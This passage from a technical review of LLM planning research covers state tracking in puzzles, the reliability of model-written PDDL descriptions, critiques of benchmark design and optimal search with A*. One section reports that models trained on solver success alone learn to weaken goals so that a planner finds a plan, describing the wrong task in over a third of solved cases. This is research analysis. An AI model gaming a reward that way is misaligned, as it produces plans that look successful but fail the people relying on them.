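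The restriction makes the search easier, but the number of tiles to track stays the same. A short program could find a shortest plan for each of these boards by trying only moves that lower the total and backtracking at dead ends. Opus 5.5 found a shortest plan about one time in ten. The strongest models clearly track the tiles correctly, so their remaining weakness on these puzzles is in search.

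### The case that models still fail at the first step

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025), whose latest version is also from October 2026, reached almost the opposite conclusion. In 58.3% of the invalid plans, the first action was impossible. Plans had an average of only 3.55 actions that could be carried out, while the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47. Armony and colleagues found no clear evidence that the models track the state, and conclude that a classical planner is necessary.

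The study tested eight models on 100 problems from each of five sets: Blocksworld with three blocks, Blocksworld with more blocks, Logistics, Elevator and Satellite. Each problem was run with four kinds of prompt, for a total of 16,000 runs. The headline figure combines the results of all eight models. Four were small open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, and only 5% to 11% of their plans were valid. For the other four, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, 41% to 54% of plans were valid.

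The researchers discarded 5,479 runs that timed out, produced nothing, or produced text their program could not read as a plan. About a third of the remaining plans were valid. If the discarded runs counted as failures, the figure would be about 22%. But a run without a readable plan does not show that a model lost track of the state. Some of these runs probably ended this way because the open models were limited to 4,096 thinking tokens and 1,024 output tokens when the prompt asked them to track the state.

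The results for the strongest models depend heavily on the prompt. The table gives the share of valid plans:

| Problems and prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger Blocksworld, PDDL | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Larger Blocksworld, English with state tracking | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Larger Blocksworld, English with one example | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Larger Blocksworld, English only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
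| Three-block Blocksworld, English only | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| Satellite, PDDL | 81% | 100% | 99% |
| Satellite, English only | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The zeros in the third row probably come from a fault in the prompts or in the program that read the answers. On those problems, the three models have identical scores on all of the study's measures, including how similar their plans are to a correct one and how many edits would repair them. Models from three companies are unlikely to fail independently in exactly the same way. This makes it hard to conclude from the results that models plan well only from formal descriptions or with instructions to write out the state.

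Other results suggest the same thing. On the three-block problems, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans from the English-only prompt could be carried out, and their actions matched a correct plan position by position. But only 38% were valid, and the usual repair was to add missing actions, so the answers look truncated.

The paper also includes results for models from 2025, including o4-mini, which averaged 91% across the three-block problems and Logistics. GPT-6 Sol scored 100% on the three-block problems and 25% on Logistics. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become so much worse at Logistics in a year.

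The 58.3% figure therefore probably reflects the test set-up more than the planning ability of current models. In five of the 20 combinations of problem set and prompt, almost no plan from any model got past its first action. These were the two plain English prompts for the larger Blocksworld problems and all three English prompts for Logistics. If runs were lost from these combinations at the average rate, the five account for about 2,600 of the roughly 4,100 plans that failed at the first step. The small open models still did badly in the other combinations, and for them the study's conclusion may well be right.

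### Models that do lose the state

Better evidence that models lose track of state comes from older and smaller models. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al. (2026) described 50 tasks in English and checked the answers against PDDL files that the models never saw. They deliberately chose four models that do not reason at length before answering, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action. Such plans made up 89% of the failures. Plans that were possible at every step but missed the goal were rare, at 2.5% to 9%.

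This is the reverse of the sliding-puzzle results, partly because the rules differ. In the hospital domain, for example, moving a patient leaves a dirty bed behind, so an outdated record soon leads to an impossible action. This happens much less readily in a sliding puzzle.

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, built agents that keep a visible record of the state, to test whether an error in the record comes before an impossible action. At each step, the model reads the record and chooses an action, then a second call to the model updates the record with what happened. A simulator holds the true state, so the researchers could check the record against it after every step.

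The experiments tested the agents on three simulated tasks: moving objects between containers, finding a way through locked doors, and running tools that depend on each other's outputs. The number of facts to track and the number of conditions on each action varied. In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five facts and always failed with 20 or more. A finer test put its breaking point at about 14 facts.

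In this set-up, models usually lost track of the state before they attempted an impossible action. The record went wrong first in 71% to 78% of the failed runs near the breaking point, typically two steps before the first impossible action. In most of the others, both happened at the same step. The action failed first in at most 3%. In Haiku's object-moving runs, the record was 84% accurate three steps before the first impossible action and 39% accurate when it happened.

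Song and Cai's larger claim is that tracking collapses suddenly at a critical load instead of getting gradually worse. A gradual decline in accuracy per step could also explain the data. Over 40 steps, an agent with 99.9% accuracy per step succeeds 96% of the time, compared with 67% at 99% accuracy and about 1.5% at 90%. If accuracy per step slips from 99.9% to 90% as the number of facts grows, success will drop sharply without any critical point. The researchers also chose the object-moving task for their main tests partly because a pilot had shown a large drop there.

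They add that stronger models reach the breaking point later, but their own estimates do not support this. GPT-4o-mini broke at about 19 facts, the larger GPT-4o at about 16, and the fourth model, Llama-3 70B, at about 10. None of these models is close to the best of 2026. Haiku also reached the goal least often in the main sliding-puzzle test.

### Why the studies disagree

The five studies differ in almost everything that affects the result:

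| Study | Strongest model tested | Form of the problem | Room to reason | Size | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | PDDL | up to 65,536 tokens | up to 477 blocks | 68% solved by the best model |
| Cheng and Ling | Astra | grid of numbers | not reported | 10 to 60 moves | 100% solved by the best three |
| Armony and colleagues | GPT-6 Sol | English or PDDL | 4,096 tokens for some runs | about 9 actions | 5% to 54% valid, by model |
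| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | GPT-4o | English | 4,096 tokens, including the plan | 2 to 63 actions | 78% solved by the best combination |
| Song and Cai | Claude Haiku 4.5 | record written by the model | not reported | 5 to 40 facts | from 100% down to 0% |

Problem size does not explain the disagreement, because the most impressive results came from the study with the largest problems. The strength of the model explains much more. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that results varied more between models (17% to 61% of solvable tasks) than between prompting methods (28% to 48%). In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), 23% of planning turns ended in an invalid plan with gpt-oss-20b, compared with 4% with GPT-5 mini.

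The token limit matters because a model needs written steps to track state. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about 30 tokens per swap in Lee's test. At that rate, the limit of 2,048 output tokens in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) would cover fewer than 70 updates, with nothing left for trying alternatives or writing the plan. A failure under such a limit shows what a model can do with few tokens, which may matter to someone paying for them, but it is weak evidence about what the model could do with more.

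Katz and colleagues' guide helps readers decide which results to trust. According to a one-page summary of the guide, researchers should define the problem precisely, state what each method guarantees, choose baselines with matching guarantees, and check plans with an independent validator. They should also report all time, memory, model calls and retries, and test on new problems of increasing size from varied domains. Corrêa and colleagues followed an earlier version of this advice, and their study meets most of it. It falls short mainly on resources, because the planners ran on one processor core while the models ran on whole data-centre machines and used far more energy.

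The guide also warns against mixing several abilities in one score. This is the main problem with Armony and colleagues' headline figure, which combines reading English, planning, finishing within a limit and writing in a machine-readable format. VAL checked their plans, but it could only check what the earlier steps passed to it.

Some of the guide's advice also applies to the more favourable studies. Katz and colleagues doubt that domains with meaningless names are a reliable test, because the names may confuse a language model for reasons unrelated to planning. GPT-5's drop of 53 tasks is therefore hard to interpret, though Gemini's small drop is encouraging either way. They also call it meaningless to count how often a method finds a shortest plan when it isn't guaranteed to find one. By that standard, Astra's 26.7% matters less than its economy of 0.830. Cheng and Ling's overall score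 is less open to this objection, since it resembles the competition's score for satisficing planners, which divides the best known cost by the plan's cost and gives zero for a failure.

### Where lost state is still the limit

Losing track of state is still a basic obstacle for models that do not reason at length, such as GPT-4o. It happens in plans of about ten actions and with 10 to 20 facts to track. Small open models probably have the same problem, although tight token limits and discarded runs make their results harder to interpret.

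GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are in between. They solved at least 90% of the sliding puzzles that needed ten moves, less than 90% of those that needed 20, and about two-thirds of those that needed 50 or 60. Almost all of their failed plans in the main set used only legal moves but ended at the wrong board. Losing track of tiles is a likely cause, though this is unproven.

State tracking no longer limits the strongest models on sliding puzzles, even in plans of 150 moves. Their remaining weakness there is inefficient search. We don't yet know whether state tracking limits them on problems with hundreds of objects and plans of a thousand steps, but Gemini's nine failures in Miconic suggest that it may. Using VAL to sort Gemini's 115 failures into impossible actions, missed goals and unfinished answers would help a lot in answering this question.

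## Whether formal descriptions written by models can be trusted

Suppose a language model writes the Blocksworld rules and makes one mistake. It leaves out the condition that a block must be clear before the hand picks it up:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (arm-empty))    ; (clear ?x) is missing
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (arm-empty))))
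```

For the three-block problem, with C on A at the start, a planner can now return this plan:

| Step | Action | State afterwards, under the flawed rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pick-up B | C on A; A on table; C clear; holding B |
| 2 | stack B on C | B on C; C on A; A on table; B clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick-up A | B on C; C on A; B clear; holding A |
| 4 | stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on A; A clear; hand empty |

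The planner tracked the state correctly but followed a wrong rule, so at the end A is on B, B is on C and C is on A, which is physically impossible. Both parts of the goal are still true, so VAL accepts the plan if it checks against the same file. An optimal planner would also return a four-action plan like this one, because the true plan has six actions.

### What each program can detect

In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) sort the results of model-written descriptions into four outcomes. Different programs can detect different ones:

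| Outcome | Parser | Planner | Independent simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad syntax | detects it | rejects the file | has no plan to run |
| No plan found | accepts the file | reports the failure, but often not the cause | has no plan to run |
| Plan fails in the real task | accepts the file | reports success | detects it |
| Plan works | accepts the file | reports success | confirms it |

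When a planner finds no plan, the description may be wrong, the task may be impossible, or the planner may have run out of time. When it finds one, neither parsing nor planning shows whether the plan will work. The flawed Blocksworld file belongs in the third row.

A working plan does not prove that the description is right. For example, the flawed file gives a correct two-action plan if the task is only to put one loose block on another.

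### PDDLCoder

PDDLCoder is an agent that writes both the domain file and the problem file from English. The English text gives the action names, the objects, the starting situation and the goal, but the agent has to work out the predicates, preconditions and effects. It can take up to 50 steps and use its tools in any order:

- *File tools* create, read and edit PDDL files, and refuse any edit that contains a syntax error.
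- *Syntax checks* come from VAL and from the stricter translation stage of Fast Downward.
- *The planner*, Fast Downward with a one-minute limit, returns a plan or a report on why it found none.
- *A plan critic*, which is a separate call to the language model, reads the English description and the plan and looks for impossible steps. It does not see the PDDL, so a wrong rule there can't mislead it.

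The agent gets no feedback from the simulator while it works. When it finishes, another model call converts the plan into the simulator's format. This conversion adds few errors, since 98.1% of converted plans worked when the PDDL was known to be correct.

Laule and colleagues built a benchmark of 711 problems in 23 domains and held back four domains, with 106 problems, for testing. These were Elevator, Hanoi, Satellite and a new one called Ring and Peg. The plans had between 2 and 557 steps. All methods in the table used DeepSeek v4 Flash, and the token counts are averages per problem:

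| Method | Bad syntax | No plan | Plan fails | Plan works | Input tokens | Output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 (89.6%) | 172,979 | 32,809 |
| Direct planning with chain of thought | – | – | 27 | 79 (74.5%) | 2,474 | 7,410 |
| ISR-LLM (direct planning with self-checking) | – | – | 32 | 74 (69.8%) | 13,467 | 22,759 |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 (45.3%) | 149,728 | 44,023 |
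| VML-PDDL (chooses among several drafts) | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 (34.9%) | 83,339 | 123,072 |

The two older translation systems did worse than asking the model directly for a plan. NL2Plan's files led to plans for 67 problems, but 19 of those plans (28%) failed in the simulator. Laule and colleagues had to adapt both systems to the benchmark, which may have hurt their scores.

PDDLCoder solved 16 more problems than direct planning, and 14 of these were in Satellite. Direct planning was slightly better in Ring and Peg, but it failed on every problem with more than 100 objects. PDDLCoder used about 70 times as many input tokens as direct planning and more than four times as many output tokens.

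Each method ran only once per problem, so a gap of five or eight problems could be due to chance alone, though a gap of 16 is unlikely to be. DeepSeek v4 Flash is also weaker than the models that now write very long plans unaided, and the study does not show whether PDDLCoder would improve on them.

### The missing condition in a real run

Laule and colleagues also tested PDDLCoder with parts removed:

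| Version | Plan fails | Plan works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 9 | 95 |
| Critic sees the plan before conversion | 11 | 87 |
| No plan critic | 28 | 73 |
| File tools only | 19 | 68 |
| Same tools in a fixed order | 25 | 60 |

Without the critic, the system solved 22 fewer problems. Also removing the planner and the separate syntax checks reduced the total by only five more. Most of the benefit of feedback therefore came from a language model's assessment of the plan, which does not guarantee correctness. The critic also roughly doubled the number of tokens. It helped most in Ring and Peg, where success fell from 93% to 40% without it.

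In one Ring and Peg run, for example, a robot had to move four rings among five pegs so that each ring ended up on the peg of its own colour. The agent's first rules let the robot take any ring from a peg, even one underneath another. The planner then produced a plan in which the robot put the yellow ring on top of the green one and pulled out the green one. The rules lacked the same condition that was missing in Blocksworld, and both the parser and the planner accepted them.

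The agent responded to the critic's objection by adding a rule that a peg can hold only one ring. The next plan worked in the simulator, so the run counted as a success. But the English description contains no such rule. Under the added rule, if five rings filled all five pegs in the wrong order, the robot could only put a lifted ring back where it came from. The planner would find no plan, although stacking rings would solve the problem. The file is therefore not a reliable description of the domain, even though it worked for one problem.

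Weaker models did much worse:

| Model | Bad syntax | No plan | Plan fails | Plan works | Direct planning works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 | 79 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 | 21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 | 5 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 66 | 17 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The last two models often repeated the same invalid edit until they ran out of steps. Gemma usually got the syntax right, but as a critic it missed many faults, and almost a third of its plans failed. It still solved three times as many problems this way as by direct planning.

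### Why preconditions go missing

In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu had nine models write domain files for about 100 domains. When the models wrote one action at a time, 65% of the first drafts had valid syntax, and this rose to 93% after up to three rounds of correction.

The content was less accurate. The researchers scored each file against a correct one, out of 100, with lower scores for missing or extra items. The corrected files averaged 86 for predicates, 70 for effects and 64 for preconditions. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that descriptions usually state what an action does but leave its conditions implicit. For example, people say that a robot picks up a block but rarely add that the block must have nothing on top of it.

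Error messages mainly helped the models fix the simplest mistakes. Syntax errors fell from 175 to 43, while errors such as using a crate where the rules require a surface rose from 35 to 40. A parser can detect both kinds of error, but not a missing precondition. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to supply the missing knowledge. It first turns the English text into short relations such as (robot, at, room) and adds word meanings from two lexical databases. The model then writes one action at a time, and a rule-based checker and a second model call review each action. Two planners then try the finished domain on one sample problem. If both fail, several model agents discuss the planners' reports and revise the rules.

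With the new system and DeepSeek v4 Flash, planners solved 95% of the test problems across ten domains, compared with 86% when the model only reasoned step by step before writing the file. In Barman, the hardest domain, the new system solved 47% of the problems and every other method solved none. The new system used 2.9 million tokens for all ten domains, while an earlier method that refines its drafts against the correct domain file used 6.6 million and solved 88% of the problems.

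However, a problem counts as "solved" here if a planner finds a plan under the generated rules. Revision also stops as soon as either planner finds any plan for the sample problem. The flawed Blocksworld file would pass that test and score 100%, because removing a condition never makes a solvable problem unsolvable.

The study's second measure, which is more informative, is the share of true preconditions and effects that appear in the generated files. Two of the researchers checked the files and found 98% of the preconditions and 97% of the effects. This is a good result, but a single omission can make a file wrong. The flawed Blocksworld file contains every effect and lacks only one of the nine preconditions. The measure also ignores unnecessary conditions, like the rule of one ring per peg.

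### When a person supplies the rules

Writing only the problem file is easier, because a person has already written the preconditions and effects. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models for this task on problems from 13 domains. If the validator or the planner rejects a file, the model gets the error report and makes a small correction, up to five times. The study compares a trained Llama model of 8 billion parameters, paired with Fast Downward, with larger models that wrote plans directly:

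| Method | Logistics | Zenotravel (air travel) | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, direct | 42.3% | 64.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude 4.6, direct | 56.1% | 97.9% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct | 56.8% | 98.9% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5, direct | 23.2% | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Fast Downward | 78.0% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not like-for-like. The Llama model had trained on Logistics and Zenotravel, and a planner searched for its plans. Its score also seems to count any file for which the planner found a plan, even if the file described the wrong task. The best direct planner came close in two of the three domains.

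Training accounted for nearly all of the gain. On the full benchmark, it raised the share of Llama's readable files that a planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and the correction loop added only 0.6 points. The study also reports that 81.2% of all plans agreed with a reference plan, but that figure is too high by its own definitions, because only about 69% of Llama's files were both readable and solvable.

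The correction loop can also introduce false facts. In one Logistics example, the model omitted a road between two places, and the planner's report helped it add the road. But if the task had not included that road, the same report could have led the model to invent it, and the loop would have stopped there because the planner could now solve the file.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, by Rosa, Santos and colleagues, measures how often accepted files are faithful. Its system accepts a problem file only if the file parses, fits the domain file, leads to a plan that VAL accepts, and passes review by a language model. The paper compares the files with correct files that the system had not seen.

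For some problems they used the equivalence test from Planetarium, a benchmark of planning problems in English and PDDL. The test turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds any facts the goal implies, and checks whether the two graphs match. In the three-block problem, "A on B, B on C" and "A on B, B on C, C on table" are the same goal because C can only be on the table, but a line-by-line comparison would treat them as different.

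The test covers only a few domains. For problems with numbers and durations, Rosa and colleagues had to require the same facts, goal and quantity to minimize, apart from the names of objects. These are the results without a worked example in the prompt:

| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: equivalent | Numbers and durations: accepted | Numbers and durations: exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
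| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 27% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% | 98% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |

Strong models now almost always describe the right task when the problem is familiar and the domain file is correct. The last column is harder to interpret, because a file can differ from the reference and still be correct. In three ordinary domains, GPT-5.5's exact matches rose from 67% to 98% when the prompt included a worked example, which suggests that most of the earlier mismatches were differences in convention. An example made little difference on problems with numbers and durations. Some of those files, at least from the smaller model, left out the quantity to minimize or named the wrong one, and a planner can't detect either error.

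The critic, GPT-4.1-mini, was also unreliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, the critic had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. A stronger model may be more reliable.

### What happens when solver success becomes the reward

Checking whether a planner finds a plan is automatic and takes little compute, which makes the result appealing as a training signal. In the simplest version, the model gets a reward of 1 if the planner finds a plan for its description and 0 otherwise. But the model also writes the problem that the planner has to solve, so it can earn the reward by dropping "A on B" from the three-block goal, which leaves a problem with a two-action solution. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, so this can happen without any intention to cheat.

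Training a model on VAL's assessment of its plans does not have this loophole if the PDDL files are fixed, because the model can't change the rules.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, measured the effect in four domains: Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper. They counted a description as faithful if its goal, objects and rules matched the correct ones and its plan also worked under the correct rules. They used this check only for evaluation, never for training:

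| Method | Planner finds a plan | Plan found and description faithful | Unfaithful share of solved cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, up to six translations | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Training on solver success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained, with solver error reports | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o, untrained, with solver error reports | 54.3% | 43.0% | 20.8% |
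| Three-role training | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Training a model only on whether the solver succeeded produced more solvable descriptions than plain translation, but slightly fewer faithful ones. More than a third of the solved cases described the wrong task, most often because the model had weakened the goal. Error reports at run time increased the number of both solvable and faithful descriptions, but at least a fifth of the solved cases still described the wrong task.

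In the three-role version, one model learns to write descriptions, predict whether the solver will succeed, and repair failed descriptions. The prediction becomes part of the reward for writing. This helps, which is surprising because the predictor also learns only from solver results. Yet its average score was 0.76 for faithful descriptions, 0.48 for solvable but unfaithful ones, and 0.19 for unsolvable ones.

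Zhang and colleagues' mathematical argument for the method assumes that solver success and correctness rarely differ, which is what is in doubt. They also report contradictory results for the version without the predictor, with 0% success in Mystery Blocksworld in one place and 13% faithful success in another. The problem with solver-only rewards follows from how the reward works, but the proposed fix needs an independent test.

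### Partial remedies

The most direct remedy is for a person to review the domain file, translated into English if necessary, as in Guan and colleagues' study. Reviewers can easily overlook a missing condition, but a test plan can expose it. For example, a reviewer could specify that the four-action Blocksworld plan must fail at its third step and that the six-action plan must succeed.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, studied repairs based on such tests in 12 domains with randomly added errors. An existing symbolic program finds the smallest set of changes that passes every test, but it ignores the names of actions and facts and often makes the wrong change. Its repairs scored 0.49 out of 1 for how well they matched the true corrections.

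GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, scored 0.87 without seeing the tests because it could infer from the names what each action should do, but its repairs passed only 82% of the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best result with the tests in the prompt, at 92%. A sensible combination would have the model propose repairs and a program run every test, but the study did not try this.

An independent simulator can catch a bad plan before anyone carries it out, but getting one is difficult. The simulators in Laule and colleagues' benchmark run on correct PDDL files, so anyone who had one would already have a correct description and would not need a model to write it. Using a simulator is more practical when one already exists for another purpose, as it does for many robots, though it checks only the plans that someone runs in it.

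Equivalence tests can also compare whole domain files. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a method that runs plans from the correct domain under the generated rules, and plans from the generated domain under the correct rules. Every correct Blocksworld plan would work under the flawed rules, but the four-action plan would fail under the correct ones. This pattern means the generated rules are too loose, while the opposite pattern suggests they are too strict. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) calls this kind of equivalence relaxed but practical, since it depends on which plans the test includes. Like Planetarium's test, this method needs a correct file, so it is more useful for measuring a system than for protecting someone who uses that system on a new task.

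When no correct file exists, a system can generate several descriptions and compare them. A simple vote made little difference in Liu, Kong and colleagues' experiments. Choosing the most common of three domain files, based on their text, raised the share of solved problems from 86% to 89% with DeepSeek v4 Flash and lowered it from 84% to 82% with GPT-5-mini. Running each file's plan under the rules of the others would probably be more useful, since any file that kept the "clear" condition would reject the four-action plan. But this fails if every file omits the same condition, as in Cao and colleagues' tests, where three models all left out the empty-hand condition.

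## What planners add in plan quality, and what each approach costs

Even with a correct description, a planner may return a plan twice as long as necessary. Some planners can prove that no shorter plan exists, but most systems that pair a planner with a language model do not use them.

### How A* search proves that a plan is shortest

The standard method is A* search, which dates from 1968. It keeps a queue of states that it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each one a score:

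f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the cost of the lowest-cost path found so far from the start to s, and h(s) is a heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. At each step, A* explores the state with the lowest score and stops if that state satisfies the goal.

The resulting plan is certain to have the lowest possible cost if the heuristic is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose A* takes a goal state from the queue at cost C, although a plan with a lower cost C′ exists. Some state n on the lower-cost plan must still be in the queue, reached at no more than its cost in that plan. Since h does not overestimate, f(n) is at most C′. The goal state has no remaining cost, so its score is C. Since C′ is lower than C, A* would have taken n first.

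For the three-block problem, an admissible heuristic is to count two actions for every block that still has to move, and one for a block already in the hand:

| State | g | h | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start, with C on A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| After unstacking C from A | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| After picking up B | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| After picking up B and stacking it on C | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| After the six-action plan | 6 | 0 | 6 |

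The fourth row shows how the failed four-step plan begins. A* leaves that state in the queue because every state along the six-action plan has a lower score, 6.

The Blocksworld heuristic that DeepSeek R1 wrote is not admissible, because it can overestimate the number of actions needed. If C is on B and B is on A, it estimates eight actions for the same goal, although six are enough. This is harmless in a greedy search for any valid plan, but A* would no longer be guaranteed to find the shortest one.

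Sampling plans from a language model cannot guarantee that the best one is optimal. A valid plan with 20 actions proves that the shortest plan has at most 20. Proving that 20 is the minimum requires ruling out every shorter sequence, and more samples only make it less likely that the model has missed a shorter plan. VAL does not help because it checks whether a plan works, not whether a better one exists. Corrêa and colleagues know of no purely generative method that guarantees optimality.

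Optimal planning is hard for planners too. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Deciding whether a plan of a given length exists is also PSPACE-complete. In Blocksworld, by contrast, only finding a shortest plan is hard.

### Most hybrids accept any valid plan

Fast Downward can run satisficing or optimal searches, so plan quality depends on the configuration. Laule and colleagues used the lama-first setting, which stops at the first plan it finds. NL2Plan uses LAMA, which is also satisficing. Both systems produce plans that are valid under the description, with no guarantee about length.

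Giving a satisficing planner more time can make its plans much shorter. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) ran two satisficing planners on Blocksworld tasks: lama-first, which stops at its first plan, and a version that keeps shortening its plan until time runs out. On the fourth group of ten tasks, the first plans averaged 146 actions and the shortened ones 65.

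Optimal planners avoid this waste but solve fewer large tasks. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 11 of 90 Blocksworld tasks from the 2023 competition, with five minutes for each. Scorpion Maidu, a related satisficing planner, solved 29 of 45 similar tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' study, though it had half an hour for each.

### Heuristics that come with a proof

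An admissible heuristic is easy to write, since one that always returns zero never overestimates. The difficulty is writing one that also guides the search well. Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write such heuristics in Lean, the language that Stein and colleagues used for policies, and prove two things about each:

1. The heuristic is zero in every goal state.
2. No action lowers it by more than the action's cost.

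Together these make the heuristic admissible. Its value must fall to zero by the end of any plan, and each action can lower it by at most that action's cost, so the starting value cannot exceed the plan's total cost.

For the elevator domain Miconic, the heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger on board, and one for each floor besides the current one that the elevator still has to visit. Every action lowers the total by at most one.

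In all 13 domains, the model produced a heuristic and a proof that Lean accepted. With these heuristics, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 tasks optimally within five minutes each, compared with 272 for Scorpion. The largest gain was in Spanner (72 tasks to Scorpion's 30), where the heuristic detects when too few usable spanners remain. Scorpion did better in five domains, including Transport and Sokoban.

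The guarantee applies only to tasks that meet the proof's assumptions, such as each block having at most one block directly on top of it. The planner checks these assumptions before searching, and it rejected three of the 1,170 tasks. All actions must also have the same cost.

Programs without such proofs can still produce good plans. In *GenePlan* (2026), a language model evolves Python planning programs. In eight domains, the programs' plans were comparable in quality to those of leading planners given 30 minutes per task. But good results on test tasks do not prove that a program always finds the shortest plan.

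### Planning one action at a time

PyPDDLEngine simulates a PDDL task for a language model. The model can use tool calls to see the current facts, list the possible actions, take one action, look up its past actions, return to the start, or check a complete plan. Göbel and colleagues tested it on 102 Blocksworld tasks from a planning competition, using Claude Haiku 4.5 with 180 seconds per task.

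Haiku also wrote whole plans from the same PDDL files. Each time a plan failed, Haiku received the original prompt again, with no information about the error, until time ran out.

| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up | Tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast Downward, either version | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | – |
| Haiku, whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 | 44,705 |
| Haiku, step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 | 254,796 |

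Simulation used about 14.4 million more tokens than Haiku's whole plans, or 4.8 million for each of the three extra tasks it solved. That small gain may be luck, because each method ran only once per task. Whole plans solved at least four tasks that simulation missed, so simulation must have solved at least seven that whole plans missed, and a split of seven to four could easily be due to chance.

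Haiku had wrongly declared those four tasks unsolvable during simulation. Göbel and colleagues argue that the simulator shows whether an action is possible but not whether it brings the goal closer. Coding agents get more useful feedback from failed tests, which can point to a specific fault. The researchers suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal after each action.

The time limit may also have held simulation back. At one call per action, a 300-action plan leaves only 0.6 seconds per call.

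In Blocksworld, Haiku could consult its earlier actions and start over, unlike the models that solved nothing in the move-by-move 8-puzzle test. Haiku's much better result supports the view that those models were handicapped by their lack of memory, although Blocksworld also needs much less search than the 8-puzzle.

### Why were the model's plans shorter?

All four methods solved 49 of the tasks. On these, Haiku's plans were usually shorter than Fast Downward's, even when Fast Downward had used the remaining time to shorten its own:

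| Position in the benchmark | Tasks solved by all | Fast Downward, first plan | Fast Downward, shortened | Haiku, whole plans | Haiku, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st group of ten | 10 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| 2nd | 10 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 30.6 |
| 3rd | 9 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 40.4 | 44.7 |
| 4th | 6 | 164.3 | 63.3 | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| 5th | 7 | 197.1 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
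| 6th | 4 | 215.5 | 144.5 | 99.5 | 124.5 |
| 8th | 3 | 142.0 | 136.7 | 139.3 | 139.3 |

Göbel and colleagues suspect that Haiku was recalling solutions from its training data, where Blocksworld is common. They point out that simulation did not shorten its plans, and that Haiku tended either to find a nearly optimal plan or to fail completely. They acknowledge that testing this would require less familiar domains.

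Alternatively, Fast Downward may have run out of time to improve its plans. The researchers consider this only a partial explanation, but it fits the results on the harder tasks, where each round of improvement takes longer.

Another possible explanation is that Haiku used a good Blocksworld strategy. Moving only the blocks in the way, then building the towers from the bottom up, often gives a nearly shortest plan without much search or any memorised solution. This would also explain why the two ways of using Haiku gave plans of similar length. The table also leaves out the tasks Haiku failed, so it shows the model at its best. Neither version of Fast Downward was optimal, so a plan shorter than theirs is not necessarily the shortest possible.

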